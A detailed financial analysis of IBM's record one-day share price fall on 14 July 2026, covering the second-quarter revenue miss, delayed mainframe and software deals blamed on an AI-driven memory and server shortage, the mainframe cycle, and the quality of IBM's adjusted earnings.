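# IBM's record one-day share price fall of July 2026 and the doubts about AI earnings

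## What IBM sells and what happened on 14 July 2026

On Tuesday 14 July 2026 IBM, the American software, consulting and computer company, told investors that its second-quarter revenue was $17.2 billion, roughly $0.7 billion below analysts' forecasts. The shares closed that day near $217, down 25.2 percent, the company's largest one-day percentage fall on record. In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*, Krishna (2026), the chief executive, attributed most of the shortfall to large deals that failed to close in time after customers moved their budgets to servers, storage and memory. A revenue shortfall of under 4 percent does not ordinarily take a quarter off the market value of a company of IBM's size, and commentators looked for a wider meaning. *Why IBM just suffered its worst stock crash of all time*, a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), suggested that the fall might be the first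 visible sign of an "earnings bubble" starting to burst, meaning that profits, as well as share prices, are too high to last.

### IBM's businesses

IBM divides its business into three main segments and a small lending arm. IBM (2026) gave these figures for them in its full second-quarter results, which came out on 22 July:

| Segment | Revenue ($ million) | Share of total | Change on a year earlier | Segment profit margin |
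|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7,761 | 45% | +5% | 32.2% |
| Consulting | 5,327 | 31% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Infrastructure | 3,835 | 22% | −7% | 21.8% |
| Financing | 186 | 1% | +12% | 58.0% |

Other revenue of $52 million brings the total to $17,162 million. Software makes up an even larger share of profit than of revenue, earning $2.5 billion of the four segments' combined $4.1 billion.

The software segment has four lines. Hybrid cloud is Red Hat, whose open-source software lets customers run the same programs on their own machines and on rented ones. Automation software manages customers' computer systems, and data software stores and moves their information. Transaction processing software runs on mainframes and does jobs such as posting a payment to an account. Consulting sells the time of people who design and run other companies' systems, which is why its margin is so much lower. Infrastructure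 is mostly hardware. It includes the IBM Z mainframes, the smaller Power servers and storage devices that IBM groups as distributed infrastructure, and the support contracts for all of these.

A mainframe is a large computer designed to process huge numbers of small transactions without losing any. Banks and card companies use mainframes to process payments, and Axios' *This "will rattle many"* also mentions airline reservations. The current model, the z17, went on sale in 2025. Sales of a new generation are concentrated in the quarters after its launch, so year-on-year growth can swing sharply while the number of customers who depend on the machines hardly changes. Revenue from IBM Z, the mainframe line, rose 51 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when the comparison was still with the last months of the older model. From the second quarter onwards, the comparison was with the z17's own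 launch.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, says in *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’* (Sataua, 2026) that a mainframe sale typically leads directly to software revenue, so a delayed purchase hurts IBM twice. Infrastructure's 22 percent share of revenue therefore understates how much IBM depends on the mainframe, because some of the revenue that depends on it is counted in the more profitable software segment.

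### How companies report and investors judge results

Listed companies in the United States report their results every quarter. Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts beforehand, and the average of these is called the consensus. Investors have already traded on the consensus by the time the results arrive, so the share price responds mainly to how far the results differ from it. A company that expects to fall well short may tell investors early by issuing a profit warning. IBM issued its warning eight days before its scheduled report, and Benzinga's *Analysts React on IBM's Worst Day on Record* notes that the company had no obligation to publish it so soon.

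Like many companies, IBM reports its profit in two ways. GAAP earnings follow American accounting rules. Adjusted earnings, which IBM calls operating (non-GAAP) earnings, leave out costs that management does not count as part of running the business. At IBM these are mainly acquisition costs, along with some pension items. In the second quarter they accounted for the difference between GAAP earnings of $2.27 a share and adjusted earnings of $2.93. The consensus for IBM refers to the adjusted figure. IBM also reports growth rates at constant currency, which are calculated as if exchange rates had not changed.

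The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by a year's forecast earnings per share. Bihani (2026), in *IBM Stock Is Down 25% From Its June Peak*, calculated it for the early June peak. The share price was $332.46 and the consensus forecast for 2026 was $12.55 a share, so investors were paying about 26.5 times forward earnings, compared with IBM's historical average of about 20.

### The share price before the warning

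IBM's shares had been unsteady all year. On 23 February they fell 13.15 percent to $223.35. Thapliyal (2026), in *IBM shares see worst crash in 25 years*, links the fall to a blog post in which the AI company Anthropic described how its programming tool, Claude Code, could modernise software written in COBOL, a decades-old language still used on many IBM mainframes. If customers could rewrite such software cheaply, they might be able to leave the mainframe. Trefis' *IBM Stock Crash* (2026) gave the same cause and put the loss for the month to that point at roughly 27 percent, on course for the worst month since 1992. Trefis nonetheless thought the market was overreacting.

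The COBOL scare of 23 February cannot explain all of that month's loss, however, because the shares had already fallen about 16 percent earlier in the month. A price of $223.35 after a 27 percent loss implies that they began February near $306, and they must have stood near $257 just before the scare. The Statesman's *Explained* (2026) reports that shares in other software companies fell around the same time because investors feared that AI tools would automate work those companies charge for.

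In April, IBM (2026) reported strong first-quarter results. Revenue rose 9 percent to $15.9 billion, or 6 percent at constant currency, with software up 11 percent and infrastructure up 15 percent. According to Bihani, adjusted earnings of $1.91 a share beat a consensus of $1.81. IBM kept its full-year forecast of more than 5 percent revenue growth at constant currency and an increase of about $1 billion in free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending. Krishna recalled in July that IBM had also told investors to expect infrastructure revenue to decline by a low single-digit percentage over the year, starting in the second quarter, because of the comparison with the z17's launch. Investors had therefore been warned of some weakness in mainframes before July, but not of its extent.

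The rise to the June peak had a different source. On 21 May the US government announced grants for companies that build quantum computers, which use the quantum states of matter to calculate and may one day solve certain problems that are beyond ordinary computers. IBM's grant was the largest, at $1 billion towards a quantum chip factory, and the company would add $1 billion of its own. The shares rose 12 percent that day. On 2 June IBM set out plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years. Several brokers published favourable notes within the same few days, and the shares reached their record of $332.46.

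The shares then slid to about $249 by 22 June. Bihani names several pressures, including a lower revenue forecast from the consulting company Accenture and signs that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was unwilling to cut interest rates. Bad results from IBM itself played no part. The shares lost 25 percent in under three weeks, the same proportion they would lose in one day in July. Bihani thought that investors at the peak had paid about $82 a share for the prospects of quantum computing, and that the slide had removed almost exactly that amount. The shares had partly recovered by the close on Monday 13 July, to about $290, a figure calculated from the next day's fall.

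### The warning and the day's trading

Krishna's letter appeared on Tuesday morning, before the New York market opened. Its figures were preliminary, but the full report confirmed them eight days later. The Associated Press's *IBM's stock tumbles* (2026) took its consensus forecasts from the data company FactSet, and Benzinga's *Why IBM Stock Is Crashing* (2026) took its revenue consensus from FactSet's competitor LSEG. The two reports' revenue forecasts agree, and their earnings forecasts differ by a cent. The growth forecasts for software and infrastructure come from Axios, which credits the comparison to analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI.

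| Second quarter of 2026 | IBM's figure | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.2 billion | about $17.86 billion |
| Revenue growth | 1% | about 5% |
| Software revenue growth | 5% | 10% |
| Infrastructure revenue growth | −7% | −3% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.93 | $3.01 to $3.02 |

Adjusted earnings were about 3 percent below forecast but 5 percent higher than a year earlier, while GAAP earnings were 2 percent lower. Software revenue fell short by about $370 million and infrastructure revenue by about $180 million, together nearly four-fifths of the total revenue miss. These estimates come from applying the forecast growth rates to revenue in the same quarter of 2025. They are rough because the growth rates are whole numbers, but they fit Krishna's statement that the trouble was in mainframes and the software that goes with them.

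IBM's shares were down by as much as 23 percent before the market opened, according to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper. They opened down 22 percent, touched a low of about 26 percent below Monday's close, and ended the day at $217.07, a loss of 25.21 percent. Most of the fall came before regular trading began, so someone who bought at the opening price lost about 4 percent by the close. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed up 0.4 percent, as Axios (2026) reported in its newsletter that afternoon.

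Lichtenberg's article gets the date of IBM's fall wrong. He writes that he phoned the economist Steve Hanke on the afternoon of 14 July, "one day after" the fall, which would put it on Monday the 13th. Krishna's letter is dated 14 July, and Sataua, writing in the same magazine, correctly says the shares fell on Tuesday.

The one-day drop was the fastest in the available records, but the closing price of $217 was not a new low. Bihani, writing in June, gave $212 as the lowest price of the preceding 52 weeks, and the February fall had left the shares only about $6 above the 14 July close.

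### The lost market value and the record

Published figures for the market value that IBM lost on 14 July disagree by a wide margin. Lichtenberg wrote of roughly $40 billion, The Statesman of about $67 billion, and the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, of nearly $70 billion. Anyone can check the sum. A close of $217.07 after a fall of 25.21 percent means a price of about $290.24 the day before, so each share lost about $73.17. IBM had 941.2 million shares outstanding on average during the second quarter, and

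941.2 million × $73.17 ≈ $68.9 billion.

IBM was worth about $273 billion before the letter and about $204 billion after it, so "nearly $70 billion" is right and the Statesman's $67 billion is slightly low. Lichtenberg's figure of $40 billion must be a mistake, because a 25 percent fall would erase that much only if IBM had been worth about $160 billion beforehand. The February fall, half as large in percentage terms, erased more than $31 billion, according to Thapliyal.

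It is less clear how far back the record goes. Lichtenberg and Sataua both call the fall the worst in the company's 115-year history, but neither cites share prices going back that far. The 115 years are IBM's age. According to IBM's *General FAQs*, the company was formed on 16 June 1911 as the Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company and took its present name in 1924. *Za IBM-om je najhujši dan v zgodovini* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, notes that its shares have traded on the American exchange only since 1916. Even a complete record of exchange prices would therefore cover only 110 years.

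Axios, citing Bloomberg, made a more modest claim, that the loss was the worst since at least 1968. The words "at least" are needed because the data begin in 1968, as does Benzinga's count of IBM's large falls. TechSpot's *IBM's stock just had its worst day since 1968* (2026) omits these words from its title, and the Free Press Journal spoke of the biggest crash in 58 years. A reader would naturally conclude that IBM's shares had a worse day in 1968, but none of these accounts offers evidence of one. The text of the TechSpot article makes a different claim, that the day was the worst in IBM's history.

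The evidence supports the claim that no day from 1968 to July 2026 was worse. It does not cover the years from 1916 to 1967, which include the crash of 1929, when the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of leading American shares, lost 12.8 percent on one day and 11.7 percent on the next. A single share could easily have fallen twice as far as the index. The claim about the longer period may well be true, but confirming it would require IBM's share prices from those years. Nusca (2026), in *We may have just witnessed the biggest share drop*, also for Fortune, wrote more cautiously that the fall "is believed to be" the biggest in IBM's modern history.

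IBM's previous worst day since 1968 was Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when the shares lost 22.96 percent by Benzinga's figures. Early on 14 July 2026 some outlets described the fall as potentially the steepest since that day, but by the close it was the larger of the two by more than two percentage points. The 1987 loss was close to the Dow's 22.6 percent and reflected almost nothing specific to IBM, whereas the general market rose slightly on 14 July 2026, so the whole of that loss was IBM's own. Benzinga counts only eight days since 1968 on which the shares lost 10 percent or more, and two of them, 23 February and 14 July 2026, came less than five months apart.

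## Why customers postponed mainframe and software purchases

Krishna attributed the bad quarter to a hardware shortage. AI data centres had taken up a large share of the world's memory chips and servers, and prices rose quickly. In June, by his account, many IBM customers spent their capital budgets on scarce hardware before prices rose further, and put off mainframe and software purchases that could wait. IBM's quarter closed on 30 June without those contracts. Independent figures confirm the shortage and the price rises, but the evidence for what customers did in June comes mostly from IBM.

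### The shortage of memory and servers

A server uses two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data the processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. Large buyers get most of their chips at contract prices, which they negotiate with the manufacturers.

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, a market research report of 31 March 2026, forecast very large increases in memory contract prices for the second quarter. Cloud companies were buying servers to run AI models, and DRAM makers were moving production towards server memory because it was more profitable. NAND makers were prioritising storage drives for data centres, and TrendForce expected little new capacity for these drives before late 2027. According to another TrendForce report, cloud companies accepted higher prices, and other customers then did the same to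 secure supply.

These increases followed a record first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. In July the investment firm Bernstein published its own second-quarter figures, which Millward (2026) reported in *IBM Q2 Miss*.

| Rise in contract prices on the previous quarter | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% | about 60% |
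| Second quarter, TrendForce's March forecast | 58–63% | 70–75% |
| Second quarter, Bernstein's July figures | 74% | about 60% |

If DRAM prices rose by 90 percent in the first quarter and 74 percent in the second, a buyer in June paid about 3.3 times the price of late 2025 (1.90 × 1.74 ≈ 3.3).

Server makers passed these costs on. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) told analysts that memory and flash made up more than half the component cost of a traditional server, The Stack reported. HPE cut the life of its price quotes from 30 days to 14 and reserved the right to raise prices between quote and shipment. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, said on 29 May that "We're repricing, it feels like, every day", according to CIO Dive. Dated list prices are harder to find, but *Why server hardware is getting more expensive in 2026*, a blog post by the cloud services seller Serverspace,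 lists increases of 17 percent at Dell from 30 March and 10 to 15 percent at HPE and Lenovo.

Krishna said some of the hardware customers wanted cost 30 percent more than in the previous quarter. Memory prices make this plausible. If memory is half of a server's component cost, a 60 percent rise in memory prices raises the total component cost by 30 percent, and a 74 percent rise, Bernstein's figure for DRAM, raises it by 37 percent. A maker that passed on only its extra costs would raise the selling price by a somewhat smaller percentage. Some buyers reported much larger increases. Paul Ponzeka, technology chief of the IT services company Abacus, told Millward that the company's blended cost of computing had risen about sevenfold in eight months, though a change in the kind of equipment it buys could account for part of that.

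Spending on servers was already growing quickly before June. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the research firm IDC, put the world market at $122.6 billion in the first quarter, 30 percent more than a year earlier. Dell's server revenue more than tripled, from $5.9 billion to $20.3 billion. These revenue figures combine higher prices with larger volumes.

Buyers in June also had reason to expect further increases, although much smaller ones. On 9 July TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast a rise of 13 to 18 percent in server DRAM prices for the third quarter and slower increases every quarter until late 2027. Several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that capped their prices, so TrendForce expected the increases to fall mainly on buyers without them. It also expected a shortage in 2027, which gave even well-supplied buyers a reason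 to stock up.

### The budget decisions of June

In his letter, Krishna dated the change in spending to the last few weeks of June. He gave more detail on the earnings call of 22 July, transcribed in StatementDog's *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He believed that customers had fully intended to sign their IBM contracts until about a month beforehand. They had not thought through how much their other hardware was rising in price, and they moved money to cover the bills when those became clear.

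After a 30 percent price increase, a company that had set aside $40 million for servers would need $52 million for the same machines, and more if it also brought forward purchases planned for the autumn. Servers and mainframes both come out of the capital budget, which companies usually keep separate from operating costs such as subscriptions. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy told Sataua that technology budgets were growing, but more slowly than prices, so customers had to cut something else.

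It is less obvious why a bank would cut back on the machine that processes its payments. Mueller, who called such delays rare, took this one as a sign of how strongly AI was drawing money from budgets. Customers can postpone an upgrade partly because the old mainframe keeps running. James Kavanaugh, IBM's finance chief, said on the call that they can also pay for mainframe software through monthly charges, which count as operating spending, and go without a large multi-year purchase for quite some time. Eventually they need newer technology, and the price difference then favours IBM. A one-quarter delay therefore has little effect on the customer but removes the whole sale from IBM's results for that quarter.

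The available evidence from other hardware makers does not settle whether customers rushed to buy in June. Antonio Neri, chief executive of HPE, one of the largest server makers, said earlier in 2026 that customers were speeding up server orders because of supply problems, according to CRN's *HPE CEO Antonio Neri*. But on 1 June, a month before IBM's quarter ended, he said that HPE had "not seen any pull in", meaning orders placed earlier than customers needed them, CIO Dive reported. Neri spoke before the weeks that Krishna described, so both accounts can be true.

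### Contracts that join hardware and software

Many customers buy mainframes and their software through enterprise licence agreements, which are large multi-year contracts that bundle many products. CRN's *IBM CEO Krishna* reports that, according to Kavanaugh, these agreements consist largely of transaction processing software, often with data and automation products added. Kavanaugh also said on the call that customers generally treat the whole agreement, including the software, as a capital investment. A customer who runs out of capital budget therefore delays hardware and software together, which causes the double loss that Mueller described.

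IBM said that "tens" of large deals slipped, and Krishna put the number in the low tens. If 20 to 30 contracts accounted for $0.5 billion of the shortfall, they were worth an average of roughly $17 million to $25 million each in the quarter. One percentage point of IBM's quarterly growth is about $170 million, so seven to ten such contracts would add or remove a point. Timing matters so much because companies generally record revenue from a perpetual licence when the customer receives the software, but record most subscription revenue gradually.

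Kavanaugh estimated that every dollar of mainframe hardware brings in more than three dollars of software through long-term commitments. Krishna attributed $400 million to $500 million of the second-quarter miss, more than half of the total, to software. Transaction processing made up 50 to 60 percent of the software in the delayed deals, and data products made up much of the rest. The delays hurt automation software less because customers now buy much of it by subscription.

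Krishna argued that the damage was confined to a "capex sensitive area of the portfolio", as Constellation Research's *IBM CEO following Q2 wipeout* (2026) quotes him. About 80 percent of IBM's annual software revenue recurs, coming from subscriptions, support contracts and charges based on use. That part grew by 8 percent. The other 20 percent is transactional and depends mostly on mainframe customers and their licence agreements. It fell by a high single-digit percentage. Taking that as 8 percent, the two parts together give

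0.8 × 8% − 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%,

which is close to the 4.6 percent growth at constant currency that IBM reported for software.

However, this growth included revenue from companies that IBM had bought. The largest recent purchase was Confluent, whose software moves data between systems as events happen. Without acquisitions, software revenue was flat, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026). If the transactional part reduced growth by 1.6 percentage points, the recurring part must have grown by only about 2 percent excluding acquisitions. This estimate assumes that all the acquired revenue is recurring, and IBM describes most of it that way. The delayed contracts can explain why software missed its forecast, but only part of why its revenue did not grow without acquisitions.

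Data software revenue rose 19 percent, but Erik Woodring, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated on the call that, excluding Confluent, it had fallen by a mid-single-digit percentage. Krishna replied that data products had suffered because they were part of the delayed deals. Kavanaugh said that limited hardware supply was also holding back Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a subscription operating system, for the second quarter in a row. This is presumably because customers who cannot get servers have no new machines to install it on.

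### Second-quarter results by product

The figures that IBM published on 22 July show large movements in opposite directions:

| Product line | Segment | Revenue change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Z mainframes | Infrastructure | −42% |
| Distributed infrastructure (Power and storage) | Infrastructure | +37% |
| Infrastructure support | Infrastructure | −1% |
| Transaction processing | Software | −8% |
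| Automation | Software | +4% |
| Hybrid cloud (Red Hat) | Software | +11% |
| Data | Software | +19% |

IBM's release does not give mainframe revenue in dollars, but the growth rates allow an estimate. Mainframes and distributed infrastructure together form a category called hybrid infrastructure, whose revenue fell 10 percent. If *z* is the mainframe's share of that category a year earlier, then

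−42*z* + 37(1 − *z*) = −10,

which gives *z* ≈ 0.59. By the same method, hybrid infrastructure made up about 71 percent of the infrastructure segment's $4.14 billion in 2025, and support made up the rest. Mainframe revenue therefore fell from about $1.75 billion to about $1.02 billion, while Power and storage rose from about $1.19 billion to about $1.63 billion. Because IBM rounds its growth rates, these estimates could be wrong by about a tenth.

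Power and storage gained about $0.44 billion, or about 60 percent of the $0.74 billion mainframes lost. This is the best evidence in IBM's own results for Krishna's explanation, since Power servers and storage are the kinds of equipment he said customers were rushing to buy. IBM also ended June with nearly $500 million of unfilled orders for this equipment. The shortage was probably not the only cause of the gain, because IBM also had a newer generation of Power servers, Power11, to sell.

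### The mainframe cycle

Mainframe revenue fell 42 percent mostly because the comparison was with the second quarter of 2025, when the z17 launched and mainframe revenue rose 70 percent. If revenue in the second quarter of 2024 was 100, it was 170 a year later and about 99 after the 42 percent fall. A fall of 41 percent would have returned revenue to its 2024 level, when the older z16 was still the current model.

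Kavanaugh said that mainframe revenue always falls in the fifth quarter of a cycle, the first to be compared with a launch quarter a year earlier. He acknowledged that this fall was larger than IBM had expected. IBM prefers to compare cumulative revenue between cycles. In its first five quarters, the z17 brought in nearly 130 percent of what the z16 had over the same period. The difference is about $1 billion, which implies total z17 revenue of roughly $4.4 billion. This comparison removes the effect of launch dates, but strong revenue in the first four quarters can obscure weakness in the fifth.

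The mainframe cycle does not explain the fall in transaction processing software. IBM (2025) reported that this line grew only 1 percent in the z17's launch quarter, and shrank 2 percent at constant currency. The 2026 quarter was therefore compared with a weak one, yet revenue still fell 8 percent. Delayed licence agreements or weaker demand could explain the decline.

### How much of the miss came from the mainframe

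Kavanaugh gave Reuters a figure for the combined effect of mainframe hardware and transaction processing software, which appears in The Standard's *IBM cuts annual revenue growth forecast as customers prioritize AI infrastructure spending*. The two had reduced IBM's growth by "over five points", when the company had expected "about a point or two". IBM's revenue a year earlier was $16.98 billion, so the amounts are:

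| | Share of year-earlier revenue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 5% | $0.85 billion |
| Expected effect | 1% to 2% | $0.17 to $0.34 billion |
| Excess | 3% to 4% | $0.51 to $0.68 billion |

The excess is 73 to 97 percent of the $0.7 billion by which IBM missed analysts' forecasts. The estimated fall in mainframe hardware alone accounts for 4.3 points of lost growth, so Kavanaugh's total is credible. The comparison with the forecast miss is less exact than it looks, because Kavanaugh measured the result against IBM's internal expectations, not analysts' forecasts.

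This calculation shows that the shortfall was in the mainframe business, but not what caused it. Poor sales work, or customers leaving the mainframe for good, would have produced the same numbers.

### Sales failures and cybersecurity

Krishna blamed IBM as well as the shortage. His letter said the conditions required perfect execution from IBM's teams and that "this quarter we faltered". Shay Boloor of the research firm Futurum attributed the delays to both customers' changed priorities and IBM's execution. The Standard reported that Brooks Idlet, an analyst at CFRA, thought the trouble in software more likely reflected problems with IBM's own hardware than weakness across the industry.

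Pricing may have been part of the failure. Krishna said that IBM had not raised its hardware prices in July, and that its sales teams had been more reluctant than competitors to warn customers of increases. Other suppliers were issuing quotes that expired within two weeks. A customer whose server quote was about to expire had good reason to buy the server first, since the mainframe price would probably still be available in July. On this view, IBM's sales approach made the shortage more harmful to IBM, because its customers had no deadline. A general collapse in IBM's ability to sell is much less likely, because Power and storage had their best quarter on record.

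IBM has since said it will extend its sales coverage to thousands more customers and hire more technical staff to work with them. Better selling in June would not have reduced IBM's dependence on contracts signed at the end of a quarter, and Futurum Research's *IBM Q2 FY 2026* (2026) argued that the company also needs to reduce that dependence.

In his letter, Krishna named cybersecurity as another distraction. In early April Anthropic released Mythos, a model that Krishna said on the call had sped up the discovery of security flaws in customers' software. This created urgent work for large banks, which are typical mainframe customers. Millward also reported that companies were reworking their budgets around security concerns and component costs.

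However, the timing fits this explanation poorly. Mythos came out nearly three months before the end of the quarter, and Krishna said that customers still intended to sign until about a month before the deals slipped. IBM did not quantify the effect. On the call, Krishna discussed Mythos mainly as an opportunity for Lightwell, a new IBM service that repairs flaws in open-source software for $1 million a year. Security work may have left customers' managers with less time to approve a mainframe contract, but IBM's figures don't show that it cost the company much revenue.

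### Whether customers are leaving the mainframe

A lasting move away from mainframes would matter far more to IBM than a delay in purchases. In *Are We Entering the Final Phase of the AI Capex Rotation?*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Dhir (2026) dated the change in spending to well before June. Dhir wrote that technology chiefs had spent two years moving money from older software and mainframe modernisation to AI infrastructure, and that IBM was one of the first major companies hurt by this. He also thought the shift was nearing its practical limits, and did not see IBM's miss as a sign of a broad fall in demand for business technology.

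Dhir's account of a two-year retreat from mainframe hardware is hard to reconcile with record z17 sales. It fits transaction processing software better, since that line was barely growing even when customers were buying many new machines. That existing weakness may have worsened in June.

IBM's main evidence that customers are not leaving the mainframe is their installed capacity, which it measures in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Customers have more than 140 million MIPS installed, and those with 85 percent of the total are keeping their capacity steady or adding to it. Kavanaugh said that IBM saw "no evidence of clients moving off the mainframe" and that installed capacity had grown by more than 15 to 20 percent since the z17's launch.

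The 85 percent figure combines customers who are growing with those who are holding steady. It measures capacity rather than the number of customers, so many small users could leave without changing it much. The remaining 15 percent, about 21 million MIPS, belongs to customers who are cutting back. Fatima Boolani, an analyst at Citi, asked on the call what was happening to them. Krishna answered only the other part of her question, about why the delayed deals were now closing.

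Independent analysts mostly agree with IBM. Bola Rotibi of CCS Insight told SiliconANGLE that her firm's research shows businesses are becoming choosier about where they run their programs but are still increasing their mainframe processing. This is the most useful outside support because it rests on separate research. Futurum Research also saw the risk as uneven timing of purchases rather than rapid displacement. Its view adds less because its article repeats IBM's capacity figures and the firm discloses that it works for technology companies, including those it discusses.

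The COBOL scare in February was about AI tools that make old mainframe programs cheap to rewrite. Neither Krishna, in his letter, nor the three analysts Sataua quoted gave this as a reason for the missed quarter. A program rewritten in a newer language can also stay on the mainframe, which can run modern languages and Linux. IBM sells its own AI coding tool for mainframe programs, watsonx Code Assistant for Z, and Kavanaugh said that its users were adding capacity three times as fast as other customers. That does not show that the tool causes growth, because customers who plan to stay on the mainframe have more reason to buy it. Kavanaugh also claimed that staying is 2 to 15 times cheaper than moving, but this is IBM's own estimate, and better AI tools would reduce the cost of moving.

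Installed capacity would in any case be slow to reflect customers' doubts about the mainframe. A bank that decided in February to leave would still need its machines in June, and long afterwards, while it rewrote and tested its systems. Its doubts would show up sooner as reluctance to sign a new multi-year licence agreement, and unsigned agreements are what IBM reported. An agreement still unsigned on 30 June could mean that the customer was short of money or that it was having second thoughts. About a third of the delayed deals had closed by 22 July, so those customers at least had not turned against the mainframe, and any that had would be among those whose deals had not closed.

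## How solid IBM's earnings were and how much came from AI

Lichtenberg asked whether profits across the market were too high to last. For IBM alone, there are three separate doubts. IBM might have misstated its profit. It might have reported its profit correctly but relied on items that are unlikely to recur. Or the profit might be sound but have little to do with AI, which would disappoint anyone who held the shares as an AI investment.

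### The gap between GAAP and adjusted earnings

IBM published the items that separate its GAAP earnings from its adjusted earnings:

| Earnings per share, second quarter | 2026 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP earnings | $2.27 | $2.31 | −$0.04 |
| Acquisition items added back | $0.58 | $0.47 | +$0.11 |
| Retirement items added back | $0.08 | $0.02 | +$0.06 |
| Adjusted earnings | $2.93 | $2.80 | +$0.13 |

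IBM's earnings per share fell 4 cents from a year earlier, but its adjusted earnings per share rose 13 cents because it added back 17 cents more than it had the year before.

Amortisation made up $665 million of the quarter's $716 million of acquisition items before tax. When IBM buys a company, it records part of the price as intangible assets, such as software code and customer relationships, and charges that part against GAAP profit over several years. The remaining $51 million covers costs such as deal fees, retention pay and restructuring.

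IBM says in its quarterly filing, *FORM 10-Q* (2026), that it leaves these charges out because their size and timing depend on which companies it buys and when. A defender could add that amortisation uses no cash. IBM also counts the cost of improving the acquired software as research and development, so adjusted earnings already include some of the cost of keeping that software valuable.

A critic would argue that acquisitions are a regular part of IBM's business. IBM spent $10.5 billion on them in the first half of 2026, up from $7.8 billion in the same period of 2025. In its prepared remarks for January's results, IBM presented the purchases of Confluent and HashiCorp, another software company, as investments that its cost savings helped to pay for. When a company excludes amortisation, the price of the finished software it buys never reduces its adjusted earnings, whereas the wages of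 programmers who write software in-house do. Even GAAP earnings may never reflect the full price, because the part that IBM cannot assign to particular assets becomes goodwill, which reduces profit only if IBM later writes it down. Goodwill stood at $74.6 billion in June, almost half of IBM's total assets.

The critic's case is limited because adjusted earnings do include some costs of buying Confluent. Interest income halved, from $172 million to $86 million, mainly because IBM had spent cash on the purchase. Kavanaugh also said on the July call that cost savings had helped IBM absorb Confluent's drag on profit. Adjusted earnings are therefore a reasonable guide to what IBM's businesses earn in a quarter, but a poor guide to the company's growth, because much of it comes from acquisitions.

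IBM has a better case for excluding the retirement item, which consists mainly of interest on past pension promises, the return IBM expects on pension investments, and the gradual recognition of past losses. These depend far more on financial markets than on software sales. IBM keeps the retirement cost of employees' current work, $261 million, in adjusted earnings, which weakens the objection that pensions are a form of pay. A critic could also object that the expected return, $627 million in the quarter, is an assumption.

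IBM's measure of adjusted profit is also stricter than that of many technology companies, which leave out the cost of paying employees in shares. Excluding that cost, which was $498 million in the quarter, would have raised IBM's adjusted pre-tax profit by about 15 percent. IBM also deducts redundancy costs.

### Other income, tax and cost savings

GAAP profit would have fallen much further without two items that have little to do with sales. "Other income", which collects gains and losses from outside the main business, rose from $39 million to $185 million. The tax rate fell from 15.5 percent to 12.6 percent. IBM breaks down other income as follows, with minus signs for losses and costs:

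| Second quarter, $ million | 2026 | 2025 | Effect on pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates and derivatives, net | −10 | −172 | +162 |
| Gains on securities and investments | 106 | 19 | +87 |
| Interest income | 86 | 172 | −86 |
| Retirement costs | −96 | −25 | −71 |
| Other | 98 | 45 | +53 |
| Total, as reported | 185 | 39 | +146 |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The largest change was in currency, where IBM lost money in 2025 and roughly broke even in 2026. The investment gains included $56 million that was unrealised, meaning IBM still held the investments and their value could fall.

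After tax, the extra other income was worth about $128 million, or 13 cents a share. The lower tax rate saved about $72 million, or 8 cents. Removing both changes gives, in millions of dollars,

(2,479 − 146) × (1 − 0.155) ≈ 1,971.

Spread over 953.3 million shares, that is $2.07 a share, about 10 percent less than a year earlier. The reported fall was 2 percent.

Other income and a lower tax rate lifted adjusted earnings even more. Adjusted earnings leave out the higher retirement cost, so other income on that measure rose from $65 million to $280 million. The adjusted tax rate fell from 17.0 percent to 15.1 percent. The same calculation gives adjusted earnings of about $2.68 a share, which is 4 percent lower than in 2025, compared with the 5 percent rise IBM reported.

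These comparisons make 2026 look more unusual than it was. IBM had other income of $233 million in the second quarter of 2024, more than in the same quarter of 2026, so 2025 was the unusual year. Over the first six months of 2026, other income was $186 million, slightly less than the $204 million of a year earlier. Other income made the second quarter look better because the year-earlier quarter was weak, but it did not raise GAAP profit for the half-year from a year earlier.

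IBM's filing lists general influences on its tax rate, such as the mix of countries where it earns its profit and the settlement of tax audits, but gives no specific cause for the lower rate. Kavanaugh said in July that the adjusted rate for the whole year should be in the mid-teens, so 15.1 percent was close to what IBM expected for the year.

Cost savings supported profit more than either of these items. IBM estimates that they cut selling and administrative expenses by 7 percent of the previous year's total, or about $350 million. The running costs of acquired businesses and higher acquisition charges offset most of that saving. Research and development spending rose by $214 million, or 10 percent, though a company straining to protect one quarter's profit would more likely have cut it. The level of IBM's profit looks ordinary, but the growth in adjusted earnings came more from other income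 and tax than from the business.

### Acquired growth and cash flow

Revenue growth also depended on acquisitions, without which software revenue was flat. If acquired companies supplied the whole $374 million increase in software revenue, IBM's total revenue would have fallen by about 1 percent without them. Acquisitions can raise the growth rate for only about a year. IBM completed its purchase of Confluent in the first quarter of 2026, so from the second quarter of 2027, year-over-year comparisons will include Confluent's full revenue in both periods, and software will need another source of growth.

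Cash flow offers a check on profit because it depends less on accounting estimates. IBM's free cash flow was $4.76 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.81 billion a year earlier. Kavanaugh said, in StatementDog's transcript of the call, that an improvement of about $700 million in adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) had gone into inventory, taxes and interest. The balance sheets support his point about inventory, which rose by $526 million in the first half of 2026 after falling by $38 million in the same months of 2025. Kavanaugh said IBM had bought parts early, before prices rose, and he expected most of the effect to reverse by December.

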